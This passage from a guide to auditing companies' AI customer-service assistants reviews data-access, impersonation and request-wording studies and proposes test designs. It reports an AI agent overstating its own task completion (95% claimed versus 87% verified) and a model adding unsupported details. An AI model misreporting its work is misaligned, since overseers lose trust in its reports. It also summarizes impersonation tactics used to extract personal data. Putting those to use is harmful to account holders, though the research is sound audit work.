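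Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, examined two people's long-used accounts at seven major services and found that none of the services met every requirement. They also compared copies of the data from 2018 and 2023. Amazon's later copy had 44 new files containing data from 2018 or before, so Amazon had probably left data out of the first copy, which the users could hardly have known when they received it. But the researchers could not strictly check the copies for completeness, because real customers forget much of what they have done over the years and nobody had logged it. Researchers who invent a customer know the full history, though it is short. An auditor could get some of both advantages by using a real account and planting a few known facts in it, such as an old address or a particular complaint.

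Much of the gap between headline success rates comes from how strictly researchers apply such checks. Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues (2020) reported the 65% at the top of the range in *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat*. They sent requests to 326 organizations, mostly popular websites, and received data from 212, after 16 days on average. They could not deliver nine requests because of faults such as a broken form or a full inbox. The 65% includes organizations that returned only some of the personal data. All the online shops, for example, supplied past orders, but only one supplied the customer's searches. Herrmann and Lindemann would probably have marked some of these replies as incomplete.

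In California, researchers have tested data brokers, which trade in people's personal information. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) covers access requests to every broker on the state's register. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), researchers sent opt-out and deletion requests on behalf of invented people and reported significant non-compliance and erroneous responses. Some errors are easy to spot because a broker is unlikely to have a genuine record of an invented person, but the method cannot show whether the broker would find and delete a real person's record. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) describes a simpler check that required no false identities. Researchers visited the websites of all 522 registered brokers to see whether they had published the legally required statistics on requests. This can reveal a missing report, but not how a broker treats a particular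 customer.

### noyb's 2026 figures

The most recent large study is the *Digital Omnibus reality check* (April 2026) by noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna. It reported that companies answered only 16.5% of noyb's access requests satisfactorily, gave incomplete replies to 53.7% and did not answer almost 30%. With 121 requests in the analysis, those percentages correspond to 20, 65 and 36 requests.

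These requests were connected with noyb's own legal cases since 2018, with at most two per company. Like complaints, they probably over-represent requests that went wrong, and many went to large technology companies. The 16.5% therefore cannot be used to estimate how often companies in general comply.

noyb published the figures to oppose a European Commission proposal that would limit access requests to "data protection purposes". It argued that customers without lawyers, or without the time to keep writing, would probably get worse results. That may well be true for the companies in its cases, but it says little about the companies that noyb never had reason to pursue. The figures are better evidence that serious failures persist, even when the customer has expert help.

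### Giving the data to the wrong person

An audit that penalizes only silence and refusal will reward a company that sends personal data to anyone who asks. This happened in Herrmann and Lindemann's website study, where the first email to each site came from an impostor using a different address from the one on the account. A quarter of the site owners sent at least some of what the impostor wanted. Some of them sent it to the real customer's address, but about 20% of all the owners would have disclosed data to the impostor. The researchers counted all complete replies to this email as correct when they calculated that 28% of sites had answered the first request correctly. A stricter audit would have counted those sent to the impostor's address as failures.

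Other researchers have made impersonation the main test. In *GDPArrrrr*, Pavur and Knerr (2019) sent requests in Knerr's name, with her consent, to about 150 organizations from a newly created email address. The letter was deliberately broad and offered proof of identity only through a secure online portal, which many organizations would not have. Slightly more than half held data on her. Of these, around a quarter sent sensitive information without checking who was asking, and 15% asked for a form of proof that the researchers thought an attacker could easily steal or forge. About 40% demanded something the impostor could not supply. Another 3% misread the letter as a deletion request and deleted her account.

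One education company sent Knerr's full US Social Security number. The researchers used only one victim, who had consented, and had no rigorous method for choosing organizations, so the "quarter" is a rough figure.

A team at Hasselt University in Belgium ran a more detailed test. Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019), in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"*, impersonated two of their own co-authors to 55 organizations and obtained personal data from 15. The result depended heavily on how the organization handled requests:

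| How the organization handled requests | Organizations | Gave data to the impersonator |
|---|---|---|
| Through an account login | 14 | 0 |
| By staff, usually by email | 41 | 15 |

Eight of the 15 would have been safe if the team had not used a doctored image of an identity card. The researchers also persuaded eight of the 41 staff-run organizations to depart from their usual procedure, for instance by claiming to have lost access to the original email account. Four of the five financial organizations gave data away, although five is too few to judge an industry.

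Bufalieri and his colleagues found the same weakness in some of the organizations that had answered their genuine requests. They chose 51 that had seemed to rely only on the sender's email address and wrote again from an address that differed by one letter. Nineteen sent the data. One of these also changed the account's login to the impostor's address. An adult website that did not send the data deleted the real user's account. The 19 were over a third of the organizations tested this way, but only about 9% of the 212 that had originally supplied data.

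Demanding more documents can put off genuine customers without stopping someone who is trying to steal their data. When Bufalieri and his colleagues sent 25 organizations an identity document with everything blacked out except the name and date of birth, 21 accepted it. The other four accepted a full but heavily pixelated copy. Some of the advertising companies in Urban's study asked for an identity card without explaining how it could prove that a cookie belonged to the person on the card.

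An auditor testing an assistant should therefore make the same request twice, once as the right customer and once as an impostor using a consenting tester's data. The company passes only if it honors the first request and refuses the second. The Hasselt results suggest that an assistant inside a logged-in banking app starts with a large advantage over one on a public web page. But that advantage could disappear if the assistant can look up other customers' accounts, or if a persuasive story can make it skip a check.

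### Adapting the method to AI assistants

Scoring each request in stages shows where requests fail, which a single success rate does not. Two companies that each honor 40% of requests could need quite different fixes if one ignores the rest and the other answers them with only half the data.

| Stage | A failure in the privacy audits | A similar failure by an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The form was broken or the inbox full | The chat window does not load or accepts only menu choices |
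| Recognized | Staff asked whether the customer had a password problem | The assistant links to an article on another subject |
| Answered | The company never replied | The assistant promises to pass on the request and nothing follows |
| Complete | The copy lacked comments and likes | The assistant shows the customer's profile but omits past complaints |
| Given to the right person | Staff sent data to a lookalike email address | The assistant reveals account details to someone who knows only a name and birth date |

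Auditors should send every company the same follow-ups, with the number and wording fixed in advance. They should report the result after the first message as well as after the final one, as Herrmann and Lindemann did (22% and 43%, respectively). This matters even more for implicit requests, because once a tester follows "What have you actually got on file about me?" with "Please send me a copy of my data," the auditor can no longer tell whether the assistant would have understood the first question as a request for the data.

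Audits are also worth repeating, since a company can change an assistant's instructions overnight. The wording should stay the same in every round, or the auditor will face the same uncertainty that Kröger and his colleagues faced after 2018.

The privacy audits provide almost no evidence on how often a company recognizes a hint, because nearly all the researchers asked for personal data in plain terms, and many cited the law. Even Urban's informal emails contained technical identifiers that would have alerted the recipient. Employees who were baffled by a formal letter would presumably miss many hints too, though a language model might not.

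The researchers also usually wrote to a privacy contact if they could find one, and Ausloos and Dewitte got faster help that way. A customer in a chat window starts with general customer service. The Dutch study is a little more relevant to that situation, because customer service departments signed 25% of the replies, privacy departments 13% and legal departments 12%.

Email audits run over weeks, but an assistant replies in seconds, so a tester can finish the whole conversation, including follow-ups, in one sitting. The company may still have a month to send the data. The auditor therefore needs one deadline for the assistant to recognize the request and another for the company to fulfill it.

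An assistant may also answer the same sentence differently twice in a row, whereas Schiphol sent everyone the same letter. Most of the privacy researchers sent each company one request per round, which is reasonable for estimating an average across many companies, but a single request is weak evidence of how any one assistant behaves. An assistant that recognizes a hint in 70% of conversations would look reliable in a single test seven times out of ten. It would pass all of five independent tests only about 17% of the time.

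Corrections are the largest gap in this research. Almost all the requests were for access or deletion, and none of these studies systematically measured whether companies fix a mistake when a customer points it out. A tester could adapt the deletion tests by telling the assistant about a wrong address, waiting for the deadline to pass, and then requesting a copy of the data to see whether the company corrected it.

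## Writing the test requests

A test message has to sound like a real customer wrote it and still have one definite meaning, which is hard when the customer never says what she wants. Auditors can do this by writing matched sets of messages in which the problem stays the same and only the request changes. They also need to try the vaguer messages on people before sending any to a company.

### Building a script

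A script needs a believable problem, one request, fixed replies and a rule for when to stop.

People who have handled complaints are a good source of believable problems. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) presents a standard set of complaint-handling test cases that researchers developed with hospitality and service professionals. The problem should also be true. A tester can pay a phone bill two days late and then ask about the late fee, but she cannot honestly deny a charge she made.

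Each script should contain only one request. If a tester asks for a refund and a person in the same message, the assistant may transfer them only because that is how it handles refunds, so the auditor can't tell whether it recognized the request for a person.

Fixed replies matter because some assistants do not act on a single request for a person. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that tracks hand-off requests across the conversation and then applies a set policy, so a tester who asks three times could get a different result from one who asks once. In the complaint-handling benchmark, some simulated customers have instructions to become less responsive after generic or repetitive answers. An auditor who wants to imitate this behavior can write the less responsive reply beforehand and use it with every company.

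The stopping rule can also change the result. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) lets a dissatisfied simulated customer leave, and counts the task as failed if the agent hasn't finished by then. In 34 of the customer-service cases in *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), company policy required the agent to pass the customer to a manager. Language models completed 71.6% of these cases with a neutral simulated customer but only 47.7% with one who gave up easily, mostly because that customer said "never mind" before the agent could arrange the hand-off. An auditor should therefore set a limit, such as four messages, and let testers leave sooner only after a hand-off, a clear refusal or, in a control conversation, an answer to their question.

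### A four-step scale of explicitness

Linguists have long classified requests by how directly people make them. Gao's *Features of request strategies in Chinese* (1999) uses a standard list of nine types, from imperatives to mild hints. Ueda's *A Corpus-Based Study of Japanese EFL Learners' Request Strategies* groups requests into direct requests, conventionally indirect requests such as "Could you...?", and hints.

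An audit needs slightly different categories. "Could you connect me to a person?" is grammatically indirect, but any employee would take it as a plain request. It does matter whether the customer names a legal right, because few customers know the law well enough to do so.

| Step | A human | Access to data | A correction | An explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer names the right | "I'm using my right under California's AB 1609 to speak to an employee." | "This is a request for my personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR." | "Under Article 16 of the GDPR, please correct my address to 14 Elm Road." | "Under Regulation B, please send me the specific reasons you refused me credit." |
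| 2. The customer states the wish plainly | "Can I talk to a person?" | "Please send me a copy of the data you have on me." | "Please change my address to 14 Elm Road." | "Why did you turn down my application?" |
| 3. The customer hints at the wish | "Is there anyone who can actually look at my account?" | "What have you actually got on file about me?" | "It'd be nice if my letters came to 14 Elm Road." | "I don't get how this was a no." |
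| 4. Only the circumstances imply it | "I've explained this three times and I keep getting the same article." | "Your email mentioned my trip to Spain, and I never told you about it." | "I haven't lived on Mill Lane since 2019." | "I've never missed a payment, and you approved me for more last year." |

Steps 1 and 2 are explicit requests, and steps 3 and 4 are implicit ones. A gap between steps 1 and 2 would suggest that customers who can cite the law get better treatment, while a drop between steps 2 and 3 would suggest that the assistant misses hints. These comparisons don't show whether a message at any step triggers a legal duty.

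Step 4 is the easiest to dispute. Ueda notes that people who hint can later deny having asked for anything. For example, a shopper who remarks that a garment is a little short can say she never asked to return it. A company can use the same ambiguity to deny that it missed a request.

### Checking that a hint is really a request

The person who writes a hint is badly placed to judge how clear it is, so other people have to read the messages before the audit begins. Otherwise, companies will have a point when they object that an auditor can make any assistant fail by being vague enough.

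*Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests* (Mannekote, Nam and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful test of indirect requests. A valid request must fit the setting and point to only one of the possible meanings. The researchers showed each message to crowdworkers, who ticked every meaning they thought it conveyed, which avoided leading questions such as "Is this customer asking for a cheap restaurant?" If a worker ticked several meanings, the message counted as ambiguous.

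An auditor can adapt this by showing a shuffled list of messages to two panels, one of ordinary readers and one of trained service staff from companies outside the audit. Neither panel should know which messages are meant to contain a request. For each message, panelists tick whether the customer wants a person, their data, a reason, a correction or general information, or is only venting. The last option matters because indirect messages can express only a feeling, which is one of the three classes that *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) uses. In an audit, a customer may want both a person and a correction, so two ticks can be correct and the auditor should count each box separately.

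Panelists also need to see the context of each request. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) varies the situation around a fixed question. "Have you done your homework?" is an order when a father says it to a daughter playing a game, but an admission when a panicked student says it to her classmates. Similarly, "Is there anyone who can look at this?" may mean something different at the start of a chat than it does after the assistant has sent two useless articles.

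Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five readers chose the same meaning. Even then, in an ordinary sample, the readers' choice matched the intended meaning only 81% of the time. It matched more often for insults and rhetorical questions than for indirect requests and offers. A language model drafted those items, but human auditors can also misjudge their own hints, so they should write many more than they need and expect to discard some.

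Five readers may be too few when each box is a yes-or-no choice. If they ticked at random, at least four of the five would tick the intended box about 19% of the time. With 20 readers, at least 16 (the same 80%) would do so less than 1% of the time.

Messages in which both panels recognize the request can go into the main results. If only one panel recognizes it, the auditor should report that message separately, and if neither does, drop it. The panels could well disagree about "Can anyone look at it?", because ordinary readers might think the customer wants to talk to a person while service staff think she wants someone to check the charge.

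Panelists who know they are looking for hidden meanings may still find more of them than a busy employee would. Mixing in ordinary complaints shows how often panelists see requests that are not there. The auditor should also settle the list of test messages before contacting any company and publish every message, including the rejected ones. An assistant that receives a vague message can still avoid failing by asking, "Would you like me to find someone to help?"

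### Control conversations

An assistant that passed every customer to an employee would get a perfect score on requests for a human without recognizing any of them. Auditors can detect this by including control conversations that contain no such request.

Suppose assistant A hands off 80% of customers who hint that they want a person, and assistant B hands off 60%. In the control requests, where customers only ask how a fee works, A hands off 75% and B hands off 5%. The hint raises A's rate by 5 percentage points and B's by 55, so there is little evidence that A understands hints. A's customers are still more likely to reach a person, which they may prefer, but if the company cut back on transfers to save money, those who hint might no longer reach one.

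Assistants may differ in how readily they refer decisions to a human, so auditors need separate controls for each one. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compared this tendency across language models and found a gap of 25 percentage points between two Qwen3.5 models and 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. It used simple prediction tasks rather than customer service, but a company's own instructions could widen the differences.

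Developers already measure both kinds of error. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a check of whether an agent hands off the conversations that warrant it and keeps the rest. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that a customer triage agent scored above 90% on both precision (the share of its hand-offs that were appropriate) and recall (the share of customers needing a hand-off who got one). An audit without controls could estimate only recall.

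A good control asks something the assistant should be able to answer. The control for a data access request could be "Do you keep a record of these chats?", for a correction request, "If I move, how long does a new address take to show up?", and for an explanation request, "How soon can I apply again?" The panels should check the controls too, and the auditor should rewrite any that more than a few people read as a request.

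### How the customer's manner changes the result

Customers can prompt a hand-off without asking for one. Deng and colleagues tested language models on 132 customer-service cases, each with a written company policy. Simulated customers, one neutral and eight with distinct personas, brought the same problems to the models. In 41 cases, the right decision was to approve the customer's request, and the policy allowed a hand-off to a manager only after a refusal. In those cases, 3.8% of conversations with the neutral customer ended in a hand-off, compared with 31.2% for one persona (179 of 574 conversations across 14 models). Of those 179 hand-offs, 152 were wrong under the grading rules.

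That persona wants to know the reason for the outcome. In one case, a company had mistakenly removed a free-returns service from a customer's plan. All 20 models tested on the case restored the service, and the customer then asked why it had been removed. Seventeen models said they could not see the cause and passed her to a manager. The other three told her it had been a system error and closed the case, and one of them added a detail that its records did not support.

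"Wrong" here means contrary to the benchmark's written policy. A customer who really wanted to know the cause might have been glad to get a manager. But a tester who keeps asking "why?" can raise the hand-off rate without ever requesting a person. Auditors should therefore use such questions in scripts that test explanations and keep them out of scripts that test access to a human, including the controls.

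Anger seems to have mattered less. The persona who became frustrated after a refusal changed the share of completed cases by only about half a percentage point. Auditors may still want to vary emotional tone while keeping the task fixed. Singh and colleagues do this by combining 22 emotions with different levels of politeness, urgency and trust, for a total of 594 conditions. Three tones, such as calm, worried and annoyed, would be enough for most audits.

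Testers should keep the same tone across the four steps of explicitness, because an angry hint is easier to recognize as a request than a cheerful one. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) divides impatient behavior into urging, threats and abuse. Testers should limit any impatience to urging ("I need this sorted today"), since a threat could set off a company's security procedures.

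These persona effects come from simulated customers and may be smaller with real ones. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that customers' personalities strongly influenced outcomes in 2,000 simulated conversations, whereas the AI's traits, especially its transparency, mattered more when real people took part.

Simulated customers also tend to be too polite. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers used phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for real people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tells its simulated customers not to summarize the agent's points or say "I understand", because real people seldom do. An auditor can avoid much of this by describing the customer's problem to ordinary people and asking what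 they would type.

### Dialect and second-language wording

Seshadri and colleagues also found a large difference in task completion between groups of real American customers. An agent using GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 50.6% of retail tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The participants wrote their own messages, so the gap may reflect which details they included as well as their dialect.

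To isolate the effect of dialect, an auditor has to keep the content of each request the same. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, did this with Amazon's live shopping assistant, Rufus. They used software based on linguists' records to put the same questions into five other dialects of English, then removed capital letters and punctuation and added typos. On a product page, Rufus gave the care instructions when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" but linked to other jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?" Overall, Rufus gave worse answers to questions in the less privileged dialects, and typos widened the gap.

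Harvey and colleagues warn that a careless translation can change more than the dialect of a request. In one widely used set of paired tweets, the people who rewrote African American English in standard English also made it more formal and often removed swear words. An auditor who used those pairs might mistake an assistant's reaction to swearing for a reaction to dialect. Native speakers should check that each version sounds natural and that the versions mean the same thing, and the auditor should vary typos and formality separately from dialect.

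Human listeners can misunderstand a request too. Harvey and colleagues cite Warren Demesme, a suspect who asked police for a "lawyer, dawg". An opinion in the Louisiana Supreme Court treated his words as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog".

Evidence is mixed on whether people hint more when writing in a second language. Ueda cites earlier research that found they do, but in Ueda's own study of people role-playing a request for a refund or exchange, five native English speakers made 11 hints in total, while 33 Japanese learners made only seven. The sample is small, but the result suggests that auditors should collect second-language wording from people who use it rather than invent it.

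Readers' backgrounds also affect how they judge a request. Gao describes a seminar at which Chinese students judged letters asking Radio Australia for textbooks. Almost all preferred the letters that relied on hints. Those letters had annoyed the station's Australian staff because it took so long to work out what the writers wanted. The panels that check second-language messages should therefore include people from the writers' background, and the auditor should report any disagreement between them and the service staff.

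Testing every combination of four kinds of request at four steps, in three dialects and three tones, would require 144 versions before any controls or repeats. A more practical design is to test the full scale in one ordinary style, then vary dialect, second-language wording or tone one at a time for a few requests.

### A matched set for one billing problem

In this example, a tester has paid a phone bill two days late and received a $9 late fee. All three versions start with the same sentence and are about the same length.

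| Version | Opening message |
|---|---|
| Explicit (step 2) | "I got a $9 late fee on my June bill. Can I talk to a person about it?" |
| Implicit (step 3) | "I got a $9 late fee on my June bill. Is there anyone who can actually look at my account?" |
| Control | "I got a $9 late fee on my June bill. How many days after the due date do you add it?" |

The tester then chooses from these replies and writes nothing else:

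| What the assistant does | Explicit | Implicit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to an article or gives a general answer | "I read that. Can I still talk to a person?" | "I read that, but it's not about my account. Is there anyone who can look at it?" | "I read that. Is it the same for every bill?" |
| Asks for details | "It was due on June 3 and I paid on June 5." | The same | The same |
| Deflects or answers a second time without offering a person | "I'd like to talk to a person, please." | The same | "OK, that's all I needed." |
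| Offers a person | "Yes, please." | "Yes, please." | "No thanks, I just wanted to know how it works." |

The implicit version ends with a plain request to help show why an assistant missed the hints. If the assistant doesn't respond to two hints but connects the tester as soon as she asks for a person, it probably failed to recognize the hints. If it doesn't respond to the plain request either, the company may not have given it a way to reach staff. The auditor should therefore record the result after the hints separately from the result after the plain request.

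The control customer turns down offers of a hand-off, so counting only completed hand-offs would make the control rate look low even if the assistant offered a person to everyone. The fair comparison is how often the assistant offers or starts a hand-off before the tester's final scripted message.

The other two steps need a little more preparation. To name the right at step 1, the tester needs an account that AB 1609 covers. At step 4, the opening could be "I've asked about this $9 late fee twice today and got the same article both times." For that to be true, the tester must already have had those two chats. The matching control needs the same history, so step 4 takes about three times as many conversations.

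## Choosing the assistants and running the conversations

Nobody keeps a register of companies that use AI assistants to answer customers, so an auditor has to build a sampling frame, the list of companies to sample from. That list determines which companies the results apply to. An auditor who tests only assistants that have been in the news will learn little about how often assistants fail in general.

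### Building a list of companies

The best way to find companies to audit depends on the standard being tested. AB 1609 has a revenue threshold, so an auditor testing compliance with the bill needs a list of large companies that serve Californians. Public companies report their revenue, but many private ones do not, so the list will miss some. For a single industry, such as banking or insurance, a regulator's register of licensed companies is usually more complete. App rankings show which services people use most, but they favor big companies and miss those whose customers mainly use a website or phone line.

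Website scans can find companies that no list covers, because chat tools often leave recognizable markers in a page's code. For *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), researchers searched a large public archive of web pages for the markers of certain chatbot plugins and found them on 10,417 websites. They warned that the count may be low because some website builders run chatbots on their own servers, where a scan cannot detect them. *Broken Gates* (2026) describes a similar scan of 350,174 landing pages for tools that block bots. The researchers treated their counts as a minimum because such tools cluster on login, sign-up and contact pages. A scan for assistants would have the same weakness, since a bank's assistant may appear only after the customer logs in.

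California's register of data brokers is a good model for a sampling frame. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, took 475 website links from it and studied the 456 that loaded. The companies had registered themselves as subject to the state's privacy law, so the researchers did not have to work out whether the law applied to each one. A registered company would also struggle to dismiss a bad result by arguing that the law does not apply to it. But brokers that ignored the duty to register are missing from the list and may well handle requests worse, so a failure rate based on the register could be too low for the whole industry.

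Whatever the source, someone has to open each company's website and app to confirm that it has an assistant. The auditor can then draw companies at random. *Appointment Wait Time Secret Shopper Survey Technical Guidance* (2024), from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance marketplace, shows how to do this for a telephone survey. Under this protocol, health insurers hire outside testers who pose as new patients and ask doctors' offices for an appointment. The testing firm draws a random sample and a reserve half as large, such as 62 primary care providers and 31 spares for a network of 108. It uses the reserve to replace any provider who is ineligible or whose office the testers cannot reach.

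An assistant audit should also keep a reserve but be more careful about which cases it replaces. In one of CMS's worked examples, 85 of 90 providers (94.4%) offered an appointment in time, above the required 90%. The testers had also tried 25 providers who had left the insurer's network and 10 whose phone numbers did not work. Excluding the 25 is reasonable. But a patient with a wrong number cannot book an appointment, and counting those 10 as failures would lower the rate to 85%. Similarly, an auditor should replace a company that turns out to have no assistant but keep one whose chat window never loads.

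### Grouping companies by sector and vendor

Many companies use an assistant built by the same vendor. If 30 of the 40 companies in an audit share one vendor's system, a single software fault could look like 30 separate failures. Auditors should therefore identify each company's vendor where they can, from the page's code or the chat window's branding, and group the companies by sector and vendor. They can then draw companies at random from every group and adjust the overall result if small groups received more than their share of the tests.

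Grouping companies by vendor also helps show where a problem comes from. If every company that uses a certain vendor fails to transfer customers, the vendor's software is the most likely cause. If one bank transfers customers and another with the same vendor does not, the banks' own instructions or staffing probably explain the difference. Companies that will not reveal their vendor need a separate group.

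### When a copy of the assistant will do

Testing a copy of an assistant is often cheaper than testing the live one. To make the copy, the auditor gives similar instructions to the same language model, then sends it messages through an application programming interface (API), which connects software directly to the model. Two 2026 studies of general-purpose chatbots show that API results can differ from what users see.

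For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the ordinary chat website. The questions came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, and they ran each one five times through each route between March and May 2026. They used new accounts with memory turned off and sent matching questions within seconds of each other, so that an update was unlikely to affect only one route.

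On average, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the websites, with gaps of 1.9 to 4.6 points across the seven systems. They were also slightly more consistent through the API, where repeated answers to the same question agreed in being right or wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the websites. The two routes often ranked the systems differently, with an average correlation of only 0.52 (1 would mean an identical order). The largest gap on a single test was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story.

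Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the websites' behavior by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' standing instructions to their API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the websites', but it barely changed the accuracy gap. Across the five systems they tested this way, the average size of the gap, regardless of which route scored higher, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same model, which may explain some of the difference. An auditor doesn't need to know the cause, because customers get whatever system is behind the website.

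Some behaviors differ between the chat website and the API by far more than three points, a gap that would hardly matter in an audit that found assistants ignoring half of all requests. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which a simulated user brought delusions or conspiracy theories to ChatGPT. Research assistants pasted the messages into the website by hand for half of the conversations, and software sent the rest through the API. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API.

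Such a referral is fairly similar to offering a hand-off. The multiple is imprecise because it comes from 14 conversations through each route, but the direction is clear. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, behaving somewhat worse on the website, so auditors cannot apply a standard correction to API results.

Harvey and colleagues advise testing a copy of an assistant only if the auditor lacks the resources to test the real one and knows the real one's underlying model and instructions. An auditor should not score any behavior that depends on safeguards the copy lacks, and should send some of the same messages to the real assistant as a check. In their study of Amazon's Rufus, they sent 720 messages by hand to the live assistant and built a copy from instructions someone had posted online and another company's model. The copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the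 time on whether an answer expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. But it had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers could not score whether its answers were correct.

A copy of a bank's assistant would have even more gaps, since it would lack the bank's records, tools and staff. Auditors could use it to try out scripts and see whether the model is likely to recognize a hint, but not to find out whether the company honors the request.

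### Human and software testers

Software testers usually cost much less than people. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) reports that commercial browser agents, language models that operate a web browser, cost between $0.05 and $1.81 per completed online survey. A person earning $20 an hour would cost $5 for a 15-minute conversation, and more if they had to wait for an employee.

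Software also sends the same words every time. Human testers can paste a script into a chat, but on the phone their tone may change after several unhelpful calls. In simulated calls for *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), AI phone agents transferred 7.6% of angry calls to a human, compared with 4.1% of calm ones. A tester who becomes irritated with one company could therefore make that company look better at transferring customers. Recorded speech would avoid this, but it cannot adapt if the assistant asks something unexpected.

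In the data-broker study, Sun and colleagues tested whether a software agent could act as an auditor by detecting "dark patterns", designs that mislead or obstruct people, on the pages where brokers accept requests for personal data. A person in California first worked through 100 randomly chosen sites, recording the screen and stopping just before submitting each request. The researchers labeled eight kinds of obstacle on these sites, then gave the same task to an agent running on GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

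On the sites it completed, the agent's labels matched the human ones 86.7% of the time when its instructions included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 70.8% of the time when they gave only definitions. The agent did well on obstacles visible on a single page, detecting 90.9% of unnecessary extra steps. But it detected only 40.5% of cases where a site hid relevant information, for example behind a disguised link or in a section the user had to expand. A company can hide its route to a human in the same way, so people should find the chat window and any "talk to an agent" option before software takes over.

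The agent's reports of its own success were also too optimistic. It reported completing 95% of the first 100 sites and 89% of the other 356, but stricter checks reduced those figures to 87% and 79%, or 81% overall. Even those checks relied partly on the agent to report its own failures. The causes were varied:

| Why the agent did not finish | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Browser crashes, network faults and timeouts | 26.7% |
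| CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) and other security barriers | 25.8% |
| Forms that it did not open or explore fully | 24.4% |
| Broken links or request pages that it could not find | 10.1% |
| Instructions in formats it could not use, such as some PDFs | 7.8% |
| Errors in its own planning or output | 5.1% |

Newer models would probably make fewer navigation errors. Security barriers are harder to deal with, because an auditor may have good reasons not to bypass them and a company's terms may prohibit automated use. Sun and colleagues did not try to bypass any. If companies with strict bot blocks also tend to make their staff hard to reach, an audit that drops them will give too favorable a result.

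The agent cost about $0.52 per company, and the researchers recommend using such agents to flag possible problems for people to review. The researchers never submitted a request, so their study does not show whether the brokers would have honored one.

Login checks are easier to handle if a person logs in and software runs the conversations. For *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of how five commercial AI agents use their memory of users, the researchers logged in by hand, completing any CAPTCHA and two-factor check. Software then used the open session to send the messages and save the replies. It had to type one character at a time into Replika, which rejected pasted text. Gemini displays its answers gradually, so the software kept rereading the page until the text stopped changing. Otherwise, an auditor could save half an answer and miss a closing offer to transfer the user to a person.

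In a sensible design for chat, people would open accounts, log in and deal with employees after a hand-off, while software would send the scripted messages before the hand-off. People would also repeat a random sample of the software's conversations. If people get noticeably better service, the company may be treating the software differently.

It is much harder to tell whether a company recognizes all the testers, human and software, and gives them special treatment. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes simulations in which auditors estimated gaps between groups fairly well from the outside if they could send enough queries, but needed access to the model's inner workings to detect a company that substituted false responses. The simulated models were small and unrelated to customer service, but the same is probably true of assistants.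 Outsiders can compare explicit and implicit requests but will struggle to prove that a company cheated.

### Accounts, timing and order

New accounts are best for testing requests for a human, because no earlier conversation can affect the result. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats for this reason, and Harvey and colleagues cleared their chat history after every message to Rufus. A customer service assistant may not have such a setting, and the company may keep a record of past contacts anyway, so using a separate account for each conversation is safest. If that is impractical, the auditor should rotate the accounts and note which requests they have already made from each.

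Tests of data access and correction need accounts seeded with known facts. If the assistant has a memory setting, the auditor should keep it either on or off throughout the main test and try the other setting on a smaller sample. Turning memory off makes companies easier to compare, but a returning customer may get a different response.

The time of day affects how long customers wait. CMS's testers call between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. in the doctor's time zone. In the British study *GP access for inclusion health groups*, mystery shoppers phoned family doctors' practices outside the busy hour from 8 to 9 a.m. Avoiding the busy hour makes sense when testing whether a practice will register a patient, but it would make a company's waiting times look shorter than they are. An audit of hand-offs should spread its conversations across business hours, including the busiest ones. A few tests at night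 can show whether the assistant offers an appointment when nobody is on shift, but the auditor should report them separately.

Employees may also recognize a repeated script. For *Evaluating the network adequacy of vision care services for children in Arizona*, five trained callers made 1,406 calls to 703 practices, posing as parents with either public or private insurance. They made the two calls to each practice a week apart and at different times of day, so that different staff would probably answer.

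An assistant audit has to balance that precaution against the risk of an update between tests. One solution is to divide the fieldwork into rounds of about a week. In each round, every company receives one explicit, one implicit and one control conversation, in random order and at different times of day. An update between rounds then affects all three versions equally. The number of rounds depends on how precise the results need to be.

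Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions in any three-hour window and stopped for two hours whenever they reached a platform's limit. Conversations that may take up an employee's time should be much less frequent.

### What to record

Each conversation needs a record detailed enough for someone else to check the result:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The account, its history and its memory setting | Earlier tests may have influenced the assistant |
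| The script and its place in the random order | The auditor can check whether later conversations went differently |
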